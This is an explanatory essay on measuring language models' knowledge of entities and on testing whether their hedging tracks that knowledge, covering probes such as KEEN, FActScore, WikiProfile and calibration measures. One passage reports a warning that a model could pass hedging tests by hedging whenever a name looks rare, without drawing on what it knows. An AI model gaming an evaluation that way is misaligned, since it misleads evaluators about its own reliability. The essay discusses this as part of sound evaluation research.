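# Estimating what a language model knows about entities, and testing its hedging against that estimate

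## What does it mean for a language model to know an entity?

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous collection of writing. In the process it picks up facts about people, places, films and companies, but very unevenly. It learns a great many about the footballer Robert Lewandowski and few or none about a player in a lower Polish league. The wording of its answers often doesn't show this difference. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models of the Polish Bielik family "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Each model answered five times per name, giving 2,520 answers in total. Two were refusals and one was hedged. The rest were unhedged assertions, including short biographies of athletes who do not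 exist.

The instruction to answer in one sentence probably discourages a model from declining to answer, but it does not forbid it. Under the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B, a Google model about the same size as the largest Bielik, declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

The problem also occurs outside Polish sport. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names, such as "Battle for Wagner", made by recombining parts of real ones and removing any that appeared in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. Six models tested on the full set treated the terms and names as real 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

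An entity is a named thing one can ask about. A fact links an entity to something else through a relation. For example, place of birth (the relation) links Napoleon (the subject) to Ajaccio (the object). Such triples are easy to turn into questions with checkable answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) defines a fact more loosely, as a proposition that links two entities, because sentences in real documents often involve several relations at once.

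A model does not take in a name whole. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-2 cuts Napoleon into "N", "ap" and "oleon", to take an example from Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and the vectors then pass through a stack of some dozens of layers. Every layer adds two things to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token by itself. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the vector for token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

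x(*i*, *ℓ*) = x(*i*, *ℓ*−1) + attention output + MLP output.

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the model computes for it there. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a name belongs to a real person. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

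### From the name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how a model recalls a fact. The account has three steps, which we can follow using the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

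The first step happens at the last token of the name. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the earliest position at which the model has the whole of "Barack Obama". Over the early layers, the hidden state there accumulates information about him, such as his office, his party and the cities he has lived in. Geva and colleagues made such information visible by converting hidden states into the vocabulary words they score highest. At layer 40 of GPT-2's 48, the words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. Most of this information comes from the early MLPs. Blanking their output at the name for ten consecutive layers cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while blanking attention cut it by less than 30%.

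The answer, however, has to appear after the final word of the prompt, "of". In step two, attention in the middle layers carries the enriched information from the name to that final position. The position already holds information from the words "was born in the city of", which roughly specifies that the answer should be a birthplace. Geva and colleagues established this order by cutting the attention links into the last position a few layers at a time. Cutting the links from the name in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Cutting the links from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers.

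In the third step, the upper layers select "Honolulu" from everything the model associates with Obama. In the GPT-2 experiments, the attribute that ranked first in the attention output had ranked, on average, only about 1,000th in the vocabulary at the name's own position. Carrying and extracting are not fully separate steps, since the same attention layers largely do both.

The evidence is limited because GPT-2 and GPT-J are small, old models, and the experiments used about 1,200 prompts for each, all of which the model answered correctly. Even on those prompts, attention visibly extracted the answer in only about 68% of the GPT-2 cases. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later found a similar circuit in Gemma 2, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, so the circuit's outline at least seems to carry over to newer models.

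A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", because some city has to come next. Cheang and colleagues found that such answers depend much less on the hidden states at the name than recalled answers do. They also point out that a model can recall a false association. Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago", so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace through the same three steps that would otherwise have produced "Honolulu".

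### Four things that "knowing" can mean

One way a model can know an entity is to recognise its name. The model's hidden states differ between names that appeared often in its training data and names that did not. Ferrando and colleagues found internal features that separate LeBron James from an invented player called Wilson Brown. But recognising a name doesn't guarantee that the model knows any facts about the entity. Lewandowski's name is as familiar to a Polish model as any athlete's, yet the small Bielik models identified people correctly and then added false honours, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

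Storing a fact, or encoding it, is a stronger condition and harder to observe. Calderon and colleagues test for it by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They count the fact as encoded if the model gets either task right in more than half of repeated tries.

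A language model can store a fact but fail to recall it, meaning produce it when asked. For example, a model may answer correctly that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it correctly answers four questions about it, two in each direction, in different phrasings. By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall roughly 26 to 34% of them directly. Part of that gap arises because one success is enough to count a fact as stored, while recall requires four. But when the models used thinking, meaning they generated intermediate text before the final answer, failures on the same four questions fell to 11 or 12%. The different criteria cannot explain this drop, so the models could evidently produce much of what they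 had failed to recall directly.

Recognising an answer is different from recognising a name. Most of the 13 models in that study could pick the right answer from a list at least as well for a reversed question as for a direct one, even though they struggled to produce the answer to the reversed question unaided. Recognising the answer requires some stored link between the two entities, which recognising a name does not. The paper compares the models' recognition of answers to the human feeling of knowing, where people expect to recognise an answer they cannot recall, but it does not claim that models remember as people do.

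The remaining sense of knowing an entity is being able to say whether one knows about it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this metacognition, which they define as awareness of one's own uncertainty and the ability to act on it. It does not require any facts about the entity. A model that holds no facts about Wilson Brown is correct when it replies that it has no information about him. The Bielik models failed at this. Their hidden states separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the wording of their answers reflected almost none of that difference.

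### Hedges, abstentions and calibration

A hedge is wording that signals doubt about an answer, as in "She was probably born in Leipzig." An abstention declines to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know where she was born." Ferrando and colleagues call this a "knowledge refusal", which distinguishes it from a refusal to help with something harmful. Studies classify these replies differently. Gottesman and Geva count "I don't know" as a hedge. Jung and Gonen count any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination, which is reasonable enough when the entity does not exist.

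Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model gives or shows and how often it is right. To measure it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose that a model answers 200 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each (the numbers are made up):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
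|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 60 | 33 | 55% | 5 points |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0 points |

The model is well calibrated when its confidence is low but overconfident when its confidence is high. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 11.5 points. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it would be zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

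A model can have zero calibration error even if its confidences don't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table is right 57.5% of the time overall, so it would have zero calibration error if it gave every answer a confidence of 57.5%. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and call the missing property discrimination.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The model in the table gets 0.66, a little below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found typical of published confidence measures on realistic factual questions.

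Pearson correlation, the usual form, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 (exactly on a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly on a rising line). Gottesman and Geva report correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 between the score of their probe, KEEN, and the share of questions about an entity that a model answers correctly.

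When a model can't reliably distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, reducing errors through abstention also means withholding many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of its correct answers. This is their main argument for hedging, which lets a model give the answer while alerting the reader to check it.

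### Judging a hedge

Suppose a model writes, "I'm not certain, but I think she was born in Gdańsk." We cannot tell from this sentence alone whether the hedge is appropriate. It probably is if the model gets most other questions about this woman wrong, but it is too cautious if the model gets nearly all of them right. Checking the birthplace does not help much either, because the model may have guessed it by luck, in which case hedging was still appropriate.

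Counting hedges or abstentions does no better. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so their good record on invented concepts may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain. A model that hedged on everything would score well on a list of invented athletes.

Testing a model's hedging requires an estimate of its knowledge that doesn't rely on its own expressions of confidence, since those are what is being tested. The procedure is to estimate how much the model knows about each entity, then check whether it hedges and abstains more often when the estimate is low. The estimate can come from the model's accuracy on questions about the entity with known answers, or from its hidden states at the entity's name, which KEEN uses to compute its score.

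Yona and colleagues propose a closely related test that evaluates one answer at a time. It compares linguistic uncertainty, the doubt an answer expresses, with intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when the model would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They also warn that a model could pass such tests with a rule of thumb, such as hedging whenever a name looks rare, without drawing on its internal state. A test based on an entity-level estimate is particularly vulnerable to this, because models often know little about entities with rare names.

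A single score for how much a model knows about an entity is coarse. A score of 55% on Napoleon, to use an example from Gottesman and Geva, doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. A model that knows little else about him may still be justified in answering that question confidently, so its hedging has to be compared with its scores over many questions and many entities before a mismatch counts against it.

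## How is a model's knowledge of an entity measured from its answers?

The most direct way to measure what a model knows about an entity is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. For an entity *s* and a set of *n* questions about it,

accuracy(*s*) = number of correct answers / *n*.

Gottesman and Geva calculated this score for 3,472 entities. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples, and wrote question templates for 42 relations, such as "Who is the father of [subj]?" There are 5.3 questions per entity on average.

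George Washington has 12 questions. Pythia 12B, an open model released in 2023, answered 8 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 0.67. It correctly named his father as Augustine Washington. When asked in what city Washington was born, it answered "Westmoreland County", which is where he was born but is not a city.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

A model can also write freely about an entity, leaving someone else to check what it wrote. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, prompted models with "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name. They split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score for a biography *y* is

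f(*y*) = number of claims in *y* that Wikipedia supports / number of claims in *y*.

A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the biographies it writes, excluding people for whom it abstains. Human annotators gave ChatGPT an average of 58% on 183 people. The score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least often.

For George Washington, Gottesman and Geva report a score of 0.74 over 35 claims, so Wikipedia supported 26 of them. For example, it supported the claim that he was the first President of the United States, but not the claim that he was educated at the College of William and Mary.

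The 0.67 and the 0.74 measure different things. The templates set the questions a model must answer, whereas a biography can leave out topics the model would get wrong. FActScore measures how much of the text is true and ignores how much the text leaves out, a limitation that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, also points out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model that stops early has an advantage. GPT-4 wrote about 61 claims per person, and Alpaca 65B about 17.

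The two Washington scores may come from different models. The only versions of Pythia 12B that Min and colleagues tested were Dolly and Oasst-pythia, both further trained to follow instructions. The biography probably came from one of these, while the 12 answers are attributed to Pythia 12B itself.

A program, rather than people, checked those 35 claims. For each of the 500 people in this part of the data, it retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked another language model whether each claim was true. The best versions of the program came within 2 points of the human score for a whole model. Their scores for a single biography may be less accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out over hundreds of biographies but not over one.

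### What can distort the scores

A model can get an answer right without knowing the fact. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, the set of about 14,000 questions from which Gottesman and Geva drew their entities. They found that some relations are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and models asked for the colour of something tended to answer "red". If an entity has only a few questions and they are of this kind, its score will overstate what the model knows about it.

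The opposite error is marking a correct answer wrong because the scorer doesn't expect its form. Gottesman and Geva therefore accept any alias that Wikidata lists for the answer. They also ask each question using several names for the entity and count it as answered correctly if any version succeeds. This avoids unfair failures but gives the model extra chances to guess. The scoring rules for both data sets count a reply as correct if the accepted answer appears anywhere in it, which can let wrong answers pass. Taken literally, the PopQA rule would accept "rendered in blue" when the answer is red, because "rendered" contains "red".

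Grading is also difficult when a correct answer is more or less detailed than the reference answer. If the reference answer for Napoleon's birthplace is France, a model may get no credit for the more precise answer "Ajaccio". Gottesman and Geva add acceptable answers at several levels of detail. Calderon and colleagues instead use a language model to grade the replies, with a separate label for answers that are correct at a different level of detail. For example, their grader gave this label to "The Black Panther Party" when the expected answer was Fred Hampton, one of the party's leaders.

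The questions themselves can be wrong. Gottesman and Geva's published template for place of death asks where the person was *born*. This may be just a typo in the paper, but if the experiments used it too, up to 343 entities have a question whose expected answer is wrong.

A more serious problem is that 5.3 questions per entity is very few. With five questions, the score can only move in steps of 20 points. If the questions were a random sample of what one might ask, the 95% confidence interval for a model that gets 3 out of 5 right would run from about 23% to 88%. For Washington's 8 out of 12, it would still run from 39% to 86%. But the questions aren't a random sample. Films get questions about directors and composers while people get questions about parents and birthplaces, so two entities with the same score may not be equally well known to the model. Scores like these are useful for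 comparing groups of hundreds of entities, but I would not trust one for a single entity.

Asking each question only once adds more noise. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model's most probable answer can be wrong even when repeated sampling would sometimes produce the right one.

Scores also depend on how abstentions are treated. Gottesman and Geva's matching rule counts "I don't know" as wrong because it contains no correct answer, while FActScore excludes abstentions. This choice can change a comparison considerably. ChatGPT abstained for 14% of the people in the human-checked set, and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, for 0.5%. If abstentions scored zero, ChatGPT's average would fall from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%, halving the gap between them.

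Counting abstentions as wrong answers and leaving them out can both distort a test of hedging. If they count as wrong, an entity on which the model often abstains gets a low accuracy, so part of any match between abstention and ignorance is built into the score. If they are left out, a model can get a perfect score by answering the one question it is sure of and abstaining on the rest. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims next to the score, which at least lets readers see how much the model answered.

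### Popularity as a cheap substitute

Writing and scoring questions is slow, so researchers often use an entity's popularity to estimate how much a model knows about it. Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by the monthly page views of the entity's Wikipedia article. Counting how often the entity occurs in the training text would be more direct, but it requires searching billions of words, and many developers do not publish their training text.

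Popularity predicts broad trends. GPT-3 answered 35% of all PopQA questions correctly, but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular entities. On those questions the much smaller GPT-Neo 6B scored 15%, so greater size mostly improved knowledge of popular entities. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model. Questions about an entity's country showed no trend, probably because the models could guess.

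Page views predict accuracy poorly for single entities. Gottesman and Geva found correlations of 0.25 to 0.32 between page views and accuracy per entity, so page views explained at most about 10% of the variation in accuracy. These correlations somewhat understate how well popularity predicts accuracy, because they use raw page views, and a few famous entities have enormous counts. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic scale with a threshold, the correlation with FActScore for one model, Vicuna 13B, rose from 0.37 to 0.65.

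Still, page views may not reflect how often an entity appears in the text a model learned from. For example, an article may attract millions of readers because of an event after the model's training ended. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with how often entities' names occurred in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a correlation of only 0.34.

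Page views seem to be better at predicting whether a name is familiar. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models gave to the names themselves. Rank correlation compares the order of the entities rather than their exact values. But a familiar name doesn't tell us which facts the model learned along with it. *LMEnt* (2025) found that accuracy follows the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it follows page views. This makes sense, since a model is unlikely to learn where someone was born from passages that never mention the place. Counting these passages requires access to the training text.

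### WikiProfile: separating storage from recall

None of these scores shows whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact or a failure of recall. Calderon and colleagues designed the WikiProfile benchmark to tell the two apart. It pairs each of 2,150 facts with ten questions.

The researchers began with the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for entities that a reader could fill in only by knowing the fact. Its instructions ruled out "South Africa" as the ending of "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", for example, because a reader could guess it from the city. Gemini then wrote the questions and used Google Search to discard any that had more than one answer. The researchers removed 43 faulty facts by hand.

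One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Its ten questions are as follows:

| What they test | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Complete a passage about the band that stops just before "Bobby Paterson"; answer a question about the bassist after reading the same passage |
| Direct recall | 2 | Name the bassist, without the passage, in two phrasings |
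| Reverse recall | 2 | Name the band, given the bassist, in two phrasings |
| Recognition | 4 | Answer the same four recall questions with four options to choose from |

Each model answers every question eight times. The grade for a question *q* is

g(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

This fraction excludes abstentions and partly correct answers, which made up less than 5% of replies. A fact counts as encoded if g(*q*) > 0.5 on *at least one* of the two encoding questions, and as known if g(*q*) > 0.5 on *all four* recall questions. Calderon and colleagues require only one success for encoding because that is enough to show that something is stored. They require all four for knowledge because a model that really knows a fact should be able to produce it however one asks.

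Running the recall questions with and without thinking then sorts facts into five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the model has not stored the fact and does not know it.
- **Recall failure:** it has stored the fact but cannot produce it, even with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** it has stored the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it has stored the fact but knows it only with thinking.
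- **Inference without encoding:** it fails the encoding test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

The 13 models came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Gemma 3. These are the results for six of them, as percentages of facts:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
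|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The columns for recall failure and recall with thinking add up to the 26 to 34% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored but could not recall directly (the paper's introduction gives 25 to 33%). Since encoding failures were so few, nearly all their errors without thinking were recall failures.

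Part of that gap comes from the stricter test for knowledge. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, whatever its type, and the questions were independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. The gap would be 33 points, even though both kinds of question were equally easy for the model.

GPT-5's results suggest that the strict test matters a lot. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. These figures imply that it could recall about 92% of its encoded facts in at least one direction, so most of the facts that failed the strict test were ones it could recall in only one direction. A model may therefore name the right bassist when asked about Love and Money, yet not know the fact by this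 definition.

Phrasing mattered much less than direction. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions in Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant effects.

They also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose. But recall failures rose partly because the larger models had more stored facts that they could fail to recall. As a share of stored facts, direct recall went up from about 6% to 47%, so size seems to have helped with both storage and recall in this family.

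Rare facts are harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with those from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. They take this to mean that recall is now the main problem with rare facts.

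That is right if we count errors, since recall accounts for far more of them. But the encoding test is lenient, and when nearly every fact passes it, there is little room for a gap. Rarity raised encoding failures about elevenfold, from 0.5% to 5.5%, and recall failures only 2.4-fold. The elevenfold figure is based on a handful of facts, so I wouldn't rely on it much, but it is a reason not to conclude that rarity no longer affects storage. For the three smallest Gemma models, the encoding gap was not clearly smaller than the recall gap.

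Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models; the exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash. This matters when measuring knowledge of an entity because the usual question sets name the entity and ask about it, and rarely test whether the model can produce the name from a description.

WikiProfile takes at most three facts from a page, so it can't replace accuracy per entity. But it gives a reason to interpret low accuracy carefully, since the model may lack the facts or may have failed to recall them.

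### Is completing a Wikipedia passage a fair test of encoding?

The passages average over 100 words, which gives a model many more clues than a bare question would. The passage about Love and Money names the other three members, the city and the year. A model that guesses well might use such details to infer an answer it had never stored.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer as a hint. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on answers of two or more tokens. They point out that a correction does not by itself prove the model had stored the fact, because the token carries information about the answer. For example, if the question asks for a capital city, the hint "Bud" leaves few candidates.

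They therefore ran further checks, which suggested that the models did have much of the missing knowledge. For most of the corrected errors, the model could also reach the right answer through its own sampled reasoning. The models also continued correct beginnings more confidently than incorrect ones that were equally probable and of the same answer type.

Several signs suggest that guessing isn't the main reason models pass the encoding test. The WikiProfile passages never contain the answer, and Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so occasional lucky guesses can't explain their results. A strong model could still be making the same good guess every time, however. A useful check would be to give models similar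 passages about events after their training ended and count how many they complete correctly.

A model may also have memorised the passage as a piece of text. It could then recite "Bobby Paterson" in the right place without having linked him to the band in a way it could use elsewhere. Calderon and colleagues would count this as encoding, which is reasonable, but most people would mean something stronger by learning a fact.

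The test seems to miss very little. For fewer than 0.5% of facts, a model failed both encoding questions but passed all four recall questions without thinking. I think the encoding rate of 95 to 98% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is an upper estimate of what they had stored. That rate is for facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training, so it may be too high for facts that appear only in obscure sources.

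### Results on newer models

Calderon and colleagues published a summary of the work in August 2026, covering the same 13 models. The closest results for newer models are in *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia. The models recognised 93 to 99% of them from the name alone.

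Wang and Song also asked the models to label people's occupation, age and country from short texts that mentioned none of these. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled in the details of the famous person with that name, and 98.6% of those labels were true of the celebrity. This is an easy test of knowledge because it has only 16 occupation categories and five age brackets, and everyone in it is famous. It doesn't show whether newer models are better at recalling facts about obscure people, which earlier models struggled with most.

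## Can that knowledge be estimated before the model writes anything?

Measuring a model's knowledge from its answers requires a set of questions about each entity and a way to grade the replies. Gottesman and Geva wanted to avoid both steps for most entities. Their probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), uses the model's hidden states from processing an entity's name, before it generates any text, to predict what share of questions about the entity it would answer correctly. This could work because a model gathers much of what it has stored about an entity at the last token of the name, before any question appears.

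### How KEEN turns a name into a score

The model first processes the prompt "This document describes Napoleon". The words before the name keep it out of the first position, where hidden states are often unusual in ways that could distort the estimate.

KEEN then takes the hidden states at "oleon", the last token of the name, from three consecutive layers about three quarters of the way through the model. In LLaMA2 7B, a Meta model with 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25. Each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

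Some of these numbers vary over a much wider range than others, so KEEN rescales each one separately. It finds the lowest and highest values that the number takes at that layer over a whole set of entities, and computes

normalised value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

This is called min-max normalisation, and it puts every number between 0 and 1. KEEN averages the three normalised vectors into a single vector **z**. It then multiplies each entry of **z** by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

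score = σ(**θ** · **z**), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Training adjusts the weights **θ** to minimize the squared difference between each entity's score and its measured accuracy, averaged over the training entities. Gottesman and Geva also tried leaving out the sigmoid, but the scores then bunched around 0.5.

Here is the calculation for a model whose hidden states have two entries instead of 4,096 (the numbers are made up):

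| Layer | First entry | Its range over all entities | Normalised | Second entry | Its range over all entities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2.0 | −2.0 to 3.0 | 0.80 | −1.0 | −2.0 to 3.0 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 1.5 | −3.0 to 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 5.5 | −3.0 to 7.0 | 0.85 | 0.5 | −1.0 to 9.0 | 0.15 |

The averages give **z** = (0.80, 0.20). With weights of 1.5 and −2.0, the total is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. KEEN therefore predicts that the model will answer 69% of questions about this entity correctly. If the model gets 3 of 5 right, the squared error is (0.69 − 0.60)², or about 0.008, and training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score.

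Each of the probes on hidden states or vocabulary scores took half an hour or less to train on one graphics processor. After that, estimating what the model knows about a new entity takes only one pass through the model. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the model questions about the entity takes 5 to 27 times as long, not counting the time to write the questions and grade the answers.

### How well the scores match accuracy

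Gottesman and Geva divided their 3,472 entities, with no overlap, into 2,223 for training the probe, 555 for choosing its settings and 694 for testing it. This separation is essential because the probe for LLaMA2 7B has more weights than there are training entities, so it could fit the training data closely without learning anything that applies to other entities.

The table gives the correlation with accuracy on the test entities. For comparison, it includes page views and two similar probes that use the output of the model's last MLP or last attention layer.

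| Model | Page views | Last MLP output | Last attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

KEEN does best for every model, though the last attention output comes within 0.04 to 0.08 of it. The exact layers don't seem to matter much. In a check on two models, the last three layers worked about as well as the usual ones, while the first three did clearly worse. All of these models are old, and the newest, LLaMA2 and Vicuna, came out in 2023.

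Gottesman and Geva also trained KEEN to predict the FActScore of biographies. The correlation was 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. These figures are less certain because the test set has only about 100 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.76 around the 0.66. For Vicuna, the logarithm of page views predicted the score almost as well.

A more demanding test is to train the probe on questions and apply it to biographies. The two data sets share only one person, so the probe can't succeed by remembering people. Its estimates still correlated with FActScore at 0.60 for Pythia 12B and 0.62 for Vicuna 13B. This suggests that the probe detects something more general than the ability to answer one set of templates.

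But mainly the ranking of the people carries over, at least for Pythia. The probe trained on questions predicted Pythia's FActScores with a root mean squared error of 27 points, compared with 12 points for the probe trained on biographies. Based on the published figures, predicting the average FActScore for everyone would have given an error of at most about 18 points. The model chooses what to write about in a biography, so it's not surprising that scores based on set questions are too high or too low overall. Using KEEN on a new kind of task would require some graded examples from that task to correct the scale.

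### What a correlation of 0.6 leaves unexplained

A correlation of 0.6 means that a straight-line prediction explains 36% (0.6 squared) of the variation in accuracy between entities. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, KEEN puts two randomly chosen entities in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its typical error for Vicuna 13B is 25 points, compared with about 30 for giving every entity the average score.

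Part of the unexplained variation is noise in the accuracy scores, since each is based on so few questions. If we treat the questions as independent draws, the published figures for Vicuna suggest that this noise makes up somewhat over a third of the total variation in scores. Even a perfect estimate of the model's underlying accuracy would then have a correlation of only about 0.8 with the scores. KEEN's correlation of 0.6 is therefore closer to the best possible result than it looks, but still well below it.

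KEEN also makes systematic errors at both ends of the scale. It scores entities too high when the model knows little about them, and too low when the model answers nearly everything correctly. Gottesman and Geva suggest that a more complex predictor may be needed. However, any predictor that minimises squared error will pull its scores towards the average when its information is incomplete. For the best straight-line predictor with a correlation *r*, an entity's expected score is

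average accuracy + *r*² × (entity's accuracy − average accuracy).

Vicuna's average accuracy is about 45%. With *r* = 0.6, the probe would give an entity a score of about 65% if Vicuna answers every question about it correctly, and about 29% if it answers none correctly. A more complex probe would widen this range only if it improved the correlation.

Because KEEN's scores are compressed, the entities it scores at 30% will include some the model knows nothing about and others it knows fairly well. Their average accuracy may well be 30%, so compression does not make the scores miscalibrated. But it is a problem for testing hedges, because a model should hedge most on the entities it knows nothing about, and the scores don't distinguish these entities from the others. KEEN is better suited to comparing large groups of entities, as Gottesman and Geva do when they show that scores fall as models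 hedge on more questions.

### Which words predict high accuracy?

Readers cannot interpret KEEN's weights because its inputs are 4,096 unnamed numbers. Gottesman and Geva therefore built a second version that converts the hidden states into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary and uses those scores as inputs. It predicts accuracy about as well as the original. They also trained a smaller version on only the 50 most influential tokens, and its predictions had correlations of 0.48 to 0.64 with accuracy.

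For Pythia 12B, the tokens that raise the predicted accuracy include "Senator", "Players" and "Quantum". Those that lower it are mostly fragments such as "jo", "dep" and "imi". Gottesman and Geva think the fragments may be signs of gaps in the model's knowledge, where the hidden state has little meaningful content. They interpret the whole words as signs of subjects the model knows well. The American senator Rand Paul, for instance, has a normalised score of 0.84 for "Senator", compared with 0.41 for the average entity. Pythia answered 55% of the questions about him correctly, against an average of 35%.

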